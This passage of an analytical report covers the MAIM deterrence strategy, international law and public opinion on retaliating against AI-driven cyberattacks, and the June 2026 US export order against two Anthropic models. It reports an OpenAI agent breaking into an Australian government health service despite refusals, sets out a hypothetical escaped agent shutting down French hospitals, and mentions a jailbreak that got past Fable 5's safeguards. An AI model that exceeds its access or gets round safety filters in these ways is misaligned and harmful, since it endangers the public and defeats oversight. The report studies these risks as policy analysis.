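American politics could also disrupt this. A president who slowed AI because of Chinese threats would look weak, and Washington might not believe the threats, since China has issued many "final warnings" without following through. Delaney thinks backing down would be easier if China accepted the same limits, or if the president could present the slowdown as America's own decision, made for safety.

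Together, these objections weaken the later stages of the argument most. Spying and some covert interference with AI companies are plausible because they require neither a clear line nor great confidence about superintelligence. It is much less plausible that such interference would persuade a superpower to give up a project it thought could decide the future.

### Prediction and recommendation

Superintelligence Strategy claims both that states will behave this way and that they should keep their projects vulnerable so that the standoff lasts. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred the two claims, and someone replying on its behalf under their essay accepted that it could have been clearer.

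The paper makes the stronger claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, whereas Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which makes the same case, expects it to "become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. Time's weaker version is more plausible, because a state cannot be deterred by a threat it has not noticed. The stronger claim is also hard to check, since successful covert sabotage would look like an ordinary engineering failure.

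Someone could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation. An American official who thinks Chinese sabotage is likely might conclude that the United States should protect its data centres and threaten severe retaliation. Delaney shows that the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. A person who thinks safety research needs many more years may accept some risk of war to get them.

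RAND researchers have proposed the opposite policy. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and defend those projects so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want an AI industry resilient enough to withstand a conflict. Under MAIM, a rival could take these defences as a sign that the United States was preparing a bid for dominance.

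### Escalation with and without sabotage

The most obvious reason to reject MAIM is the risk of war. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM and an unrestrained AI race both raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and they say they cannot tell which raises it more.

In a race, a government that expects to lose has a motive for preventive war. AI might also help states find each other's submarines and mobile missiles, which would make every nuclear power more nervous, and the race would leave officials less time to negotiate limits. Under MAIM, the danger comes from the threats themselves. The standoff works only if every important decision-maker knows about it and believes in it. If AI companies became very hard to hack, perhaps because their own models were constantly fixing flaws, missiles would be the only threat left. One side might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly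 believed that its rival was training a dangerous model there.

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rate the risk of war as high both if states threaten sabotage and if the American government races to superintelligence. They think sabotage carries a lower risk of losing control of AI than a race does, because it slows development. They prefer an international agreement that would let governments halt dangerous AI work, and they rate its risk of war as low. The danger of escalation is therefore a good reason to prefer an agreement to MAIM, if one is achievable, but a poor reason to prefer a race to MAIM.

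### After a foreign company's agents cause damage

MAIM is about a future that a government fears, whereas AI-driven cyber disruption would give a government something that had already happened to respond to. In a small example from June 2026, an OpenAI model got into an Australian health statistics service. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that it "didn't accept no for an answer", according to New Vision's *Australian PM says OpenAI hacked government health website* (2026). Cory Alpert, in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), called this the first incident to raise the prospect of AI systems causing hostile actions without any political decision.

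Albanese directed his response at OpenAI. *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* (The Information) reports that he spoke with the company's chief executive and that officials began checking whether the model had entered other systems. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he also complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. He threatened the company with legal consequences, according to *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* (Combs, 2026). Australia is a US ally and the harm was slight, so its response is weak evidence of what China would do if an American agent shut down Chinese hospitals.

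None of the main writers on MAIM works through that harder case, so what follows is inference. In some ways a strike would be easier to justify after real damage. The victim's government could point to closed hospitals and a named company, and would not have to persuade anyone that superintelligence was coming or that a rival would misuse it. An escaped agent would also be evidence for one of the two fears behind MAIM, that a rival will lose control of its AI.

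But a strike would be a poor remedy. If the company had already turned the agents off, destroying its data centre would protect nobody, and if people elsewhere were running copies of the model, the agents would keep running after the strike. The data centre might also serve businesses and hospitals in many countries, including the one the agents had attacked. Mazarr similarly argues that strikes on AI projects could not remedy separate harms from AI, such as attacks on infrastructure or systems that slip out of control.

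The home government's interests would also differ between a race for superintelligence and an accidental cyber disruption. In a race, Washington would want the American project to succeed, so a Chinese request to stop it would probably fail. If an American company's agents were disrupting Chinese hospitals, Washington would have a strong practical reason to stop them, whether or not it had a legal duty to. It could order the company to shut them down within hours, while a Chinese attack on the company would turn an embarrassing accident into a confrontation between nuclear powers. Demands on the home government, lawsuits and limits on the company's business in the victim's country are therefore more likely than an attack.

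Sabotage would become more likely if those demands failed and the damage continued. Washington might deny that the agents were American, or protect the company because its own spies used the same model. China might then suspect that the accident was a deliberate operation. The most proportionate way for China to use force would be a cyberattack on the specific servers running the agents, and even that would count as overt sabotage in MAIM's terms. A missile strike would still be very unlikely.

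If a government already feared American dominance, a week of closed hospitals would give it a public reason to attack a project it had wanted to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to find sabotage easier to defend, at home and abroad, once its purpose seems to be self-preservation. The government might target the data centre where the company was training its next model, even if the agents had been running somewhere else.

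## How severe and how certain an attack must be before force follows

People who expect restraint and people who fear escalation disagree first about how much harm a cyberattack must do, and how sure the victim must be of who attacked, before a government uses force. International law sets one threshold, though governments interpret it differently. Surveys and wargames give some idea of where voters and officials would set their own.

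### The legal threshold

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other. A state may still use force if the Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". The states that signed the Charter in 1945 were thinking of armies, so lawyers have had to work out what a cyberattack would need to do to count as an armed attack.

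Discussions of this threshold usually start from a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The court held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that their scale and effects distinguish them from lesser ones. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide by international experts to the law of cyber operations, applies the same test to hacking. A cyber operation that kills a number of people or destroys a lot of property is an armed attack, just as a bombing with the same results would be. Spying and brief interruptions to non-essential services do not qualify. The experts could not agree about cases in between, such as an attack that crashes a major stock exchange.

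The manual is not binding, and some governments accept a lower threshold for using force. The United States has long held that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence, even one the court would consider too small. France said in 2019 that considerable economic damage might be enough, without any deaths. NotPetya arguably met that standard, but its victims did not publicly claim a right to use force against Russia over it. Governments seem more interested in keeping the right to respond with force than in exercising it.

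A state that has suffered an armed attack may use force only if it is necessary to stop the attack or prevent another, and proportionate to that aim. Using force purely to punish an attack that is over is a reprisal, which is illegal. But the response does not have to be of the same kind, so a state could lawfully answer a lethal cyberattack with missiles if nothing milder would stop it.

### An escaped agent that disables hospitals

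Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and disable hospitals across France, and several dozen patients die. Nobody in the US government ordered this or knew about it. The deaths would probably make the attack severe enough for self-defence, but lawyers disagree about whether it matters that the attack was an accident. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that only scale and effects count, not intention. However, in a 2003 case about American strikes on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice considered whether Iran had specifically meant to harm the United States.

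The larger obstacle is that a company's act does not normally count as its government's. The UN's International Law Commission finished rules on this in 2001, and lawyers generally treat them as reflecting customary law. Under these rules, a state is responsible for what a private group does on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has read "control" strictly. In the Nicaragua case, it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses because it had not controlled those particular operations. An AI company with a Pentagon contract would be much further from government control than the contras were.

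The answer changes if the agents were working for the government. Britain would be responsible for damage by agents that its AI Security Institute was running, even if they exceeded their instructions. The United States would probably also be responsible for damage by an American company that hacked foreign criminals under the presidential memorandum of August 2026, because the company would be acting on the government's behalf and with its written approval.

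In the hospital example, France could not use force against the United States, nor could it strike the company's data centre as long as Washington was willing to order the company to turn the agents off. The American government has argued since 2001 that a victim may attack a private group on another state's territory if that state is unwilling or unable to stop it, but that condition would not be met here. France itself rejects this argument except against groups that resemble states, such as Islamic State when it held territory.

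If Washington did nothing, France could argue that the United States had itself broken a duty. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged British warships, on the principle that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. France says this duty applies to cyberspace. Britain and Israel have said that state practice does not yet make it binding there, and a UN expert group in 2015 listed it only as a voluntary norm.

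The duty is also limited. According to the Tallinn experts, it begins when a state knows about the harmful activity, and requires the state to take feasible steps to stop it. It doesn't require a government to watch every company in case something goes wrong. OpenAI had a warning weeks before the July break-in at Hugging Face, but a company's knowledge doesn't count as its government's. A country that relies on companies to report their own accidents could therefore avoid responsibility because it didn't know about them.

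If the United States did know and let the agents run, France could take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts, short of force, that pressure a wrongdoing state to stop. For example, it could suspend an obligation under an aviation treaty, or break into the American servers and disable the agents. Countermeasures have to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and France would normally have to give notice first, except in an emergency. It could take them only against the United States, and only if the United States itself had broken an obligation, so the company's carelessness alone would not justify them.

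The plea of necessity fits an escaped agent better, because it does not depend on any state being at fault. A state can use it to excuse an otherwise illegal act if that act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Keeping hospitals open would surely count as an essential interest. If the company did not answer its phone and American officials needed two days to find the right servers, France might lawfully hack those servers to save patients that night.

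The plea of necessity fails if a call to Washington would have been enough, because hacking the servers was then not the only way to avert the danger. It also fails if the operation seriously harms an essential interest of the United States, for instance by cutting off a data centre that American hospitals use. A state that contributed substantially to the danger cannot rely on the plea, and a state that can rely on it may still owe compensation. Necessity would not justify a missile strike, because it cannot excuse aggression.

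| French response | Against whom | When it would be lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution, damages claims, a ban on the company's products in France | The company | Immediately, if French law provides for it |
| Protests, expelling diplomats | The United States | Immediately |
| Countermeasures | The United States | If it broke a duty, for example by knowingly letting the agents run, assuming that duty exists |
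| Hacking the servers under the plea of necessity | The agents | If nothing else would stop a grave and imminent danger, and the United States suffers no serious harm |
| Military self-defence | The data centre | Only if force alone would end an armed attack. On France's own view, a state must normally be responsible for that attack |

Governments can therefore respond lawfully from the first day, but nearly all forcible responses are lawful only if the United States refuses to help or acts too slowly. If the US government wanted to avoid a confrontation, it could remove most of the legal basis for using force by quickly ordering a shutdown.

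### How sure the law requires a state to be

International law sets no numerical threshold for how certain a state must be about who attacked it. For self-defence, the Tallinn experts would judge a state by what it could reasonably conclude from the information it had at the time. A stricter reading of Article 51 requires that an armed attack actually occurred, so an honest mistake is no excuse.

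States have shown some sympathy for honest mistakes in using force. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not be illegal, and several other governments seemed to agree. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic would tentatively limit this excuse to reasonable mistakes made when there is no time to deliberate. It probably would not cover a president who wrongly blamed China for a blackout and retaliated a week later.

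According to the International Law Commission, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, so if France took them against the wrong country, France would itself be breaking the law. A plea of necessity, by contrast, can succeed even if nobody knows who the attacker was. This could make it useful in the first hours of an AI-driven attack, when a government may be able to find the machines doing the damage but not the people behind them.

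### Whether deaths make the public want force

Legal thresholds matter only if governments heed them, and elected governments also heed voters. In 2017 two political scientists at Cornell University published what they believed was the first experiment on how Americans would want to answer a cyberattack. They recruited 2,000 people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and told them that Russia had attacked the United States. In some versions the hackers emptied bank accounts, costing Americans $3 billion or $30 billion. In others they caused meltdowns at nuclear power stations, which killed hundreds or thousands of people.

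Deaths from the cyberattack raised support for airstrikes on Russia by about 32 percentage points. Since roughly a third of all respondents supported airstrikes, this implies that about one in six supported them when the attack caused only financial losses, and about half when it killed people. The size of the attack mattered much less. Increasing the number of victims from hundreds to thousands, or the losses from $3 billion to $30 billion, added about 4 points, which just missed statistical significance. Deaths did not affect support for sanctions or for a similar cyberattack in return.

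The lethal attack also spread radiation across part of the country, so some respondents may have reacted to the meltdown more than to the deaths. This weakens what otherwise looks like strong evidence of a threshold at the first deaths. Sarah Kreps, of Cornell, and Jacquelyn Schneider, then at the Naval War College, dealt with this better in a later experiment on almost 1,100 Americans, which they summarised in Good Authority. They kept the damage the same and changed the weapon. Schneider's slides, *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, list nine versions of an attack on an American power plant. The attacker used hacking, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon, and the result was economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout.

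Respondents were less willing to support force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack that killed as many people. When thousands died, 42 per cent supported retaliatory airstrikes after a cyberattack, compared with 55 per cent after a conventional attack and 62 per cent after a nuclear one. Kreps and Schneider suggest that respondents could not imagine a cyberattack on the scale of 11 September, doubted that anyone could identify the culprit, or found an attack without explosions less frightening. Even so, a president who wanted to bomb another country over a cyberattack that deadly would have substantial public support.

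The gap may also depend on how people learn about the attack. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel professionally made television reports of terrorist attacks on railways. Viewers supported military retaliation much less after a cyberattack than after a conventional one if nobody died, but this difference disappeared if people died. Viewers' anger explained their support for retaliation better than their fear did, and a television report probably makes people angrier than a written paragraph does. The attackers were also terrorists, and the public may be more willing to bomb terrorists than a powerful state.

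Experiments by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, summarised in Inkstick's *Ladder Theory*, found that support for harsh retaliation rose gradually with the severity of the attack, whereas some other studies find a sharp increase at the first death. Americans thought that billions of dollars of damage deserved about the same response as several deaths. They generally preferred to answer hacking with hacking, but a severe attack produced some pressure for harsher measures, especially if the attacker was a US citizen. Being American may therefore not protect an AI company from public anger at home.

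Deaths abroad may matter less. In December 2022 researchers asked 1,424 Americans about a cyberattack on an ally, either by Russia on Britain or by China on Japan. Half the respondents read that more than a hundred people had died, and half read a reminder that the United States had promised to defend the ally. All of them read that the attacker could respond to retaliation with an equivalent strike on the United States, a risk that most such surveys leave out. On a six-point scale, average support was 3.37 for a cyber response and 3.26 for a conventional military one, both just below the midpoint.

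The deaths made no significant difference to either figure. Reminding respondents of the treaty raised support for a cyber reply but not for a military one, as did naming the countries as Russia and Britain instead of China and Japan. Respondents who knew more about cybersecurity were more willing to honour the treaty but, when people had died, less willing to retaliate by hacking. They may have found the scenario implausible or understood the risks better. Officials who handle cyberattacks are probably more like these respondents than like the average one.

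On balance, people seem more willing to support military force when an attack kills their fellow citizens. The experiments don't reliably show how many deaths this takes, and they suggest that hacking back would usually be more popular than bombing.

### How sure the public wants to be

The Cornell researchers also told some respondents that Russia was "probably" responsible and others that it was "almost certainly" responsible, and this made no appreciable difference to how they wanted to respond. But when respondents read that the intelligence assessment had bipartisan backing, support for sanctions, for a cyberattack and for airstrikes each rose by about 6 points.

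Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They varied the kind of attack, its consequences, how certain the government was of the culprit and how long it took to find out. Covertness, meaning slow discovery and uncertain blame, had the largest effect, making people less willing to retaliate. The effect was the same when the attack was physical. Support for retaliation was high throughout, and the scale of the damage did not affect it.

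These results conflict, but perhaps less than they seem to. Respondents may not notice the difference between "probably" and "almost certainly" but still care a great deal whether the government names the attacker the same week or the following year. Shandler and colleagues cite research by Jardine and Porter in which ambiguity about who attacked severely reduced support for retaliation.

If delay does reduce public anger, incidents involving AI companies could be more politically dangerous than their damage suggests, because a company that confesses quickly, as OpenAI did in July, gives people someone to blame while they are still angry. A quick confession also makes war by mistake less likely, so it is still better for everyone except possibly the company.

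The finding about party agreement is less reassuring about mistaken blame. If leaders of both parties blamed China for a blackout, as a few influential Americans do in Robert Wright's scenario, the public might not examine the evidence closely. Shandler and colleagues also cite psychological research in which angry people became more willing to punish groups that merely resembled the culprit. A criminal gang that used a Chinese model could make Americans angry at China in this way.

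However, governments do not always act on the blame they assign. In a 2024 study of public cyberattacks in the Gulf, Yehonatan Abramson and Gil Baram found that states looked for ways to save face and de-escalate even when they were highly confident about who had attacked them. Certainty about the attacker may be nearly necessary for deliberate retaliation, but it may give governments little reason to retaliate.

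### Whom people would strike

In most surveys, respondents choose how to retaliate but not against whom. That omission is serious for an escaped AI agent, because the victim could go after the company, its home government or neither. The best available evidence comes from *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026), a study of 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets considered a scenario in which attackers crossed into Somalia and caused casualties among four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attack was either armed or cyber, and the attackers were the Iranian army, Iranian-sponsored insurgents, or insurgents with no named sponsor.

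The headline result is that 40.7 per cent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and only 5.0 per cent after an armed one, but much of this gap comes from how the researchers defined escalation. They counted any armed reply to a cyberattack as escalation, whereas cadets who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army could not escalate, because the strongest option listed was an armed attack on Iran.

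Sukin and Hedgecock therefore compared the answers with what random choices would have produced. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54 per cent escalated, compared with 43 per cent expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9 per cent did, compared with 29 per cent expected by chance. So the pattern is real, but the difference is much smaller than eightfold.

About a third of cadets would have answered a cyberattack with armed force, so such an attack can draw an armed response, at least when soldiers have been hurt. But they mostly wanted to retaliate against whoever had carried out the attack. When the Iranian army was responsible, 27 per cent chose an armed attack on Iran. When the attackers were insurgents with known ties to Iran, only 7 per cent did, although 71 per cent of the cadets who read that version thought the ties were strong. When the insurgents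 had no named sponsor, 72 per cent wanted to retaliate against the group and 8 per cent against the state they suspected.

If people think about AI companies in a similar way to armed gangs, despite the differences between them, a foreign public would direct its anger at the company and mostly not at the American government. Fines, bans and perhaps sabotage of the company would then be more popular than an attack on the United States. But Washington would regard sabotage of an American data centre as an attack on the United States. The cadets' scenario did not raise this problem because the insurgents were outside Iran.

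Leaders may also be able to satisfy public demands for revenge with a cyber operation, while keeping the conflict small. Sukin and Hedgecock cite a 2025 article by Ryan Shandler, who argues that voters do not clearly distinguish cyber operations from military ones.

### What teams do in wargames

Wargames come closer than surveys to how a cabinet decides, because they give a group of people a crisis, assigned roles and limited information, whereas a survey respondent decides alone in a few minutes. Jensen and Valeriano ran a crisis game and then repeated it as a survey of 800 people. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) reports that about 52 per cent of the survey respondents chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent preferred to escalate with offensive action. In the game itself, players acting as Chinese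 leaders tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments.

These results support the case for restraint in an ordinary crisis, but a crisis between two nuclear powers could go differently. The Atlantic Council points out that no two nuclear-armed peers have yet used cyber operations against each other in such a crisis. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) therefore ran a game, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, with 580 players in 115 teams, at universities, military colleges and laboratories in several countries and online. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and most were senior professionals.

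Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power. A neighbour of equal strength had taken over a disputed region, and in a second, worse scenario it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first. The researchers randomly varied whether a team had a cyber exploit that would probably stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons for a while, and whether the team learned that the enemy had such an exploit against them. Some teams were in both situations, and some in neither.

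In the second scenario, 21 per cent of the teams that had only the exploit used nuclear weapons, as did 11 per cent of those that had both the exploit and the weakness. No team without an exploit did. Many strategists had expected the teams with the weakness to be the most dangerous, because a state that might lose its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them early. In the first scenario no team used nuclear weapons, but 38 to 41 per cent of the teams with an exploit put their nuclear forces on alert, compared with 28 per cent of the others.

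Teams with the weakness often said it made them more careful because they doubted their weapons would work. Teams with the exploit became overconfident. The briefing warned them they could not know how long the exploit would last, yet between 82 and 92 per cent used it in the second scenario. About 30 per cent of teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Many teams combined the exploit with special forces raids or air strikes to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons while the enemy could not launch them.

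The weakness also created a less immediate danger, because some teams responded to it by letting junior commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch, which would make an accidental war more likely. One team ordered lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked its command system, even if the attack consisted only of hacking.

These results rest on small numbers, since nuclear weapons appeared in 9 per cent of the second-scenario games, or about ten teams at most. Schneider and colleagues also acknowledge that the exploit was far more effective than a real one would probably be. The teams faced no opponent who could respond to their moves. But the direction of the result is worth taking seriously, because powerful AI models could give more governments this kind of confidence. A state might be more dangerous in a crisis if it has just acquired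 an excellent hacking model than if it has just discovered how vulnerable it is.

### An experiment that would settle more

None of these experiments has an AI system as the attacker. Most participants are American, a problem shared by research on autonomous weapons, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. The paper adds that scenarios in that research often involve terrorists, whom respondents may be unusually willing to attack. American responses are not a safe guide to how Chinese or French voters, let alone their leaders, would react to an American company's agents.

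Answers to hypothetical questions may also exaggerate support for force, because respondents do not have to live with the deaths or face re-election. Kreps and Schneider note that in wargames, American decision-makers have been more likely to ignore a cyberattack of any severity than to answer it with military force. A real crisis could also increase support for force, because living through a week of closed hospitals would make people angrier than reading about it. The experiments are better evidence of which facts change people's minds than of how many people would support a war.

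A more useful survey would keep the damage the same and change who caused it. Hospitals close for a week, and the attacker is one of these:

- a foreign military unit using its own AI model;
- a criminal gang using an open-weight model;
- an American company's escaped agents, which Washington helps to stop within a day;
- the same agents, which Washington refuses to stop.

The survey could set the number of deaths at none, 12 or 300. It could give the government's confidence in its evidence as 60 or 95 per cent, because people seem to ignore words such as "probably". Respondents would read what retaliation might follow, then choose a target and a response, from a lawsuit to a missile strike. If support for strikes stayed low in all four versions even with 300 dead, the case for restraint would be much stronger. If support jumped when Washington refused to help, the home government's behaviour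 would matter more than the AI, as it does in law.

The survey should include people outside the United States. This is feasible, since *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) used the polling company Ipsos to question 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and Taiwan, in January 2026 about military uses of AI. The retaliation survey would need a larger sample in each country. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support for strikes from 20 to 25 per cent, it would need about 1,100 people in each group being compared. With one group for each of the four attackers, that is about 4,400 people per country.

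Former officials should then play the two company versions as a wargame, with an opposing team that can respond. There are far fewer former officials than voters, so the game could detect only large effects. For the same 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference with 50 teams playing each version, the share using force would have to rise from, for example, 10 per cent when Washington cooperated to 32 per cent when it refused.

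## The US order against two Anthropic models in June 2026

Surveys and wargames record how people react to imagined attacks, but in June 2026 the US government acted against a real AI company. It made Anthropic withdraw two models because officials feared what hackers could do with them. Washington had never before restricted the release of a leading AI model. The government was acting on a risk, since nobody is known to have caused any disruption with the two models. It lifted the controls after 18 days.

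### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive work.

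Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

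On 12 June the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for every customer worldwide.

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by that Sunday. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). But a US official told Axios that the company's first changes did not satisfy the NSA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

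On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. They were more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic's foreign employees also got Mythos 5 back, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again from 1 July. Even then, Anthropic kept consulting the government about which other Glasswing members could have Mythos 5.

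During the talks Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also stops more harmless requests. The company made some broader promises too:

- Government testers will get early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them.
- Anthropic will quickly tell officials about patterns of misuse and serious jailbreaks, meaning ways round a model's safeguards.
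- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research with the government.
- It will work with officials and other companies on a voluntary security standard.

Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years. It also began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The industry had no agreed scale in June, which is probably one reason Anthropic and the government disagreed so sharply about Amazon's report.

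### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Normally the department publishes rules setting out which exports need a licence and for which countries. It can act more quickly by sending an "is-informed" letter, in which it privately notifies one company that certain exports now need a licence. From then on, the company breaks the law if it makes those exports without one.

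The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* adds that a public rule often follows such a letter. No previous letter was known to be as broad as the one to Anthropic.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties for disobeying it.

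The order applied to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" doctrine, which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in America as exporting it. A French engineer in San Francisco therefore needed a licence, as did a customer in Paris and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so the only way to comply that evening was to shut Americans out of the two models as well. Its other models stayed available.

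Commerce used an export law to force a domestic recall of the models, and Lutnick seems to have wanted this result. According to the US official, Amodei read the letter, realised that the models would have to go offline, and called Lutnick back that night, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

The order's legal basis was weak in several places. Mayer Brown, a law firm, points out that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if the customer does not receive the underlying code or technology. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Lutnick had also used a regulation about particular countries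 to restrict foreigners from every country.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick questions about it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had skipped a required public notice process, what evidence it had, and whether it had tested rival models against the same standard.

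Anthropic did not sue over the letter before the controls ended, but one of its customers did. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a judge to decide whether they were legal.

### How serious the bypass was

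Officials feared that the bypass would give ordinary users of Fable 5 the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for users of Mythos 5. Anthropic strongly disagreed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, describes the vulnerabilities shown in the demonstration it had reviewed as minor, simple and previously known, and says other public models could find them too.

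Anthropic later found in tests that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same.

Anthropic was judging its own product, but many outside experts agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). More than 100 security experts and executives asked the administration to lift the order, arguing that Anthropic's Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

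That defence is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than any other model. Some people thought the company had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who remarked that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

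Anthropic's tests are strong evidence that this bypass gave hackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the next one would be harmless. The company had said openly that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually. An official could therefore accept everything Anthropic said about Amazon's report and still not want Fable 5 to be publicly available that week.

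Some press accounts suggested that officials wanted safeguards nobody could get round. No company could have met that standard, and Anthropic warned that applying it would stop all new releases by leading developers. In the end the government accepted a filter that almost always blocks the known technique, along with promises about future testing. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is compatible with the US official's account of the talks only if the agencies at first considered even very strong safeguards insufficient.

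### What happened on 12 June

The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". Another source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and nobody had objected.

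Officials said they had spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI who had often attacked Anthropic, wrote publicly that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, that Amodei refused, and that the government then reluctantly issued the order (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

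These accounts differ mainly on how reasonable the request was. In both, the government asked first and issued a binding order only after Anthropic objected. The order came a few hours after the request, which left little time to check whether other models had the same weakness.

Amazon's role is less clear. The company has not discussed what it told officials, and reports conflict on whether the government had asked for its opinion of Fable 5. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a strong financial reason not to harm the company. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of models from every leading developer. According to Axios, at least five other companies contacted officials around the same time, so Amazon may have started the alarm without being its only cause.

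### Why the government acted

Officials evidently had worries about the underlying model beyond the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and which only selected organisations could use.

One explanation for the order was that the government's computers were not ready. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports an official as saying that the model had to stay locked down until the national security agencies had strengthened their defences, which might take a few weeks. On this account, the order was meant to give the agencies time to prepare, and Anthropic could not have prevented it by fixing Fable 5 more quickly.

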